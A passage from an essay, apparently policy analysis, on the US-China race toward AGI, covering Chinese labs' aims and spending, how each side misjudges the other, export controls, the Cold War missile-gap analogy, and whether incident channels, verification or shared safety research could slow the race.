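Chinese companies are less cautious. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post on the Chinese debate, reports that by November 2026 Zhipu (Z.ai) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". But these companies may not mean what Americans mean by AGI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese labs define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

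Chinese spending on AI is large but doesn't suggest an all-out race. It is poor evidence of what China wants, though, because Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips. In early 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of financing over five years, and Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on computing over three years. American companies may spend a trillion dollars in 2027 alone.

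The PLA's aim of matching or overtaking the American military is good evidence of military competition. But the PLA writes mostly about targeting, command and drones, which an army can want without trying to build superintelligence.

Some official Chinese publications urge caution. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026) carried an interview with the AI researcher Zeng Yi headlined "Better slow than sorry". In November an article in the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that a sudden explosion in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. A government determined to build such AI first would have little reason to tell its officials this. However, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view.

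By late 2026, several Chinese companies had joined American ones in the race to AGI, with encouragement from the Chinese state. There is still no good public evidence that Beijing has put the whole country behind the effort, or that it thinks the first to build AGI will dominate the world. The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project proves little, because the American race is also mainly between private companies.

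### How each side gets the other wrong

Americans have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated China's AI capabilities. In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had already lost the AI contest to China. OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 months later. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the United States was two or three years ahead. DeepSeek's R1 caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model the following winter.

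Schmidt's view was common. Zhang (2026) writes that for years Washington mostly assumed America's lead in AI would be large and lasting. In *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, Ningrong Liu (2026) recalls that Americans used to think of China as a "fast follower".

DeepSeek's R1 model surprised commentators, and within about a week they went from underestimating Chinese AI to overestimating it. They called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, and some thought China had leapt ahead. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* argued at the time that China had not. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips obtained before American export controls covered them, and Western companies already knew many of its methods. That judgement has held up fairly well for general models,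 since American ones were still ahead in late 2026.

An observer can also both overestimate a rival's intentions and underestimate its abilities. Before DeepSeek released R1, many people in Washington seem to have believed that China was desperate to win the AGI race and that its labs were years behind. In Richardson's model these errors partly cancel out, because y is a single number. In practice, a government that makes both errors is anxious about what its rival intends and unprepared for what it can do.

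Analysts can also misjudge a rival by searching for the wrong terms. American labs talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Qian found that the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", so an analyst searching for it would have missed both. An analyst who counted mentions of AGI might also have mistaken a bid for state funding for a national goal.

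Chinese observers have sometimes treated American companies as arms of the American state, as PLA researchers did when AlphaGo won at Go. They make the error of mirror-imaging if they assume that Washington can direct Google the way Beijing can direct a Chinese company. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven suggests that Washington lacks that control.

But American companies do have close ties to the state. Di thinks the technology industry influences the government rather than the reverse, because the industry's right wing supplies the Trump administration with money and senior officials. The reported CIA briefings for AI companies will make it harder to persuade anyone in Beijing that the labs are independent. Americans who see Chinese labs as arms of the state also have more evidence than before because, according to Asia Society, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned.

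Some Chinese writers may be underestimating the American approach. In September 2025 Di predicted that the American AI bubble would burst and cited firms that had found AI slower than human programmers. MiniMax's announcement came only five months later. In October 2026 the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that American spending on AI had done little for productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jiang may be right about the economy, but a Chinese official could wrongly conclude from his argument that American labs are no longer a threat.

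### Can a false belief make itself true?

Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into one. American export controls are the most likely way this would happen. Chan thinks the controls are slowing Chinese labs for now but also giving China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter American controls lead China to look for ways to pressure the United States, including over Taiwan.

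An American official who sees China spending heavily on chips in 2026 may conclude that the original fear was justified. But only some of that spending is a reaction to US chip controls. China announced Made in China 2025, its plan for greater self-reliance in technology, seven years before Washington imposed broad controls in October 2022. In Richardson's terms, the controls probably increased an effort that already had a large g, the motives for a buildup that don't depend on the rival's current capabilities.

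### The missile gap

The best-known case of a race based partly on a mistake began after Sputnik. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

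By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four. The United States was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the air force and Congress wanted them. In 1967 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

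The correction that removed an American fear made Soviet weakness more urgent for Moscow. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States had far more nuclear power, so Soviet leaders knew their bluff had failed. A year later Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and historians commonly cite the wish to close the real gap as one of his motives.

The comparison with AI is useful but loose. Americans in 1960 overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had, whereas the dispute about China is largely over what it intends to build. Unlike missiles, AI also "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the chips inside are doing. But Americans can download and test many of China's best models, which they couldn't do with Soviet missiles.

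### Would better knowledge calm the race?

Accurate information would slow a race in which each side overestimates the other. In the worked example, if two sides stopped overestimating each other by 50%, their effort would fall from 40 to 20. But if each had been seeing only half of the other's effort, accurate information would raise their effort from 13.3 to 20. Americans have both overestimated and underestimated China, so more information could raise or lower their effort.

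Accurate intelligence could also intensify the race by revealing a gap that the trailing country wants to close. If Beijing learned that an American lab had an unreleased model that could do most of its own research, Chinese leaders might go from exploring AGI to racing for it. If Washington learned the same about a Chinese lab, the pressure to drop safety tests would be intense.

Information is also less likely to change the minds of people who find the race useful. A company that opposes regulation can cite a Chinese lead as a reason to hurry, or an American lead as something to protect. Kennedy's administration kept building missiles after learning that the missile gap did not exist, and an AI company could similarly keep its data centres.

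Official talks could correct some false alarms. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, though the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Qi Haotian wants such a channel to have a narrow purpose. If an AI system caused a dangerous failure, officials would quickly tell each other when it happened, which sector it affected, whether there were signs of faked signals and how confident they were about who was responsible, leaving the question of blame for later. This could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would reveal little about how hard either is working on AGI.

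An agreement to limit that work would need much closer monitoring. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes developing ways to verify such agreements, including controls built into AI chips. However, an inspector who sees enough to know what a lab is training may also learn how the lab trains it. Each government would then have to give its rival some of the secrets it accuses the rival of stealing. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would make counting chips much less useful.

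They are more hopeful about sharing safety research, because neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These locks make weapons safer without improving their performance, but AI safety methods are harder to separate from performance. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models safer, and it also helped turn them into products like ChatGPT.
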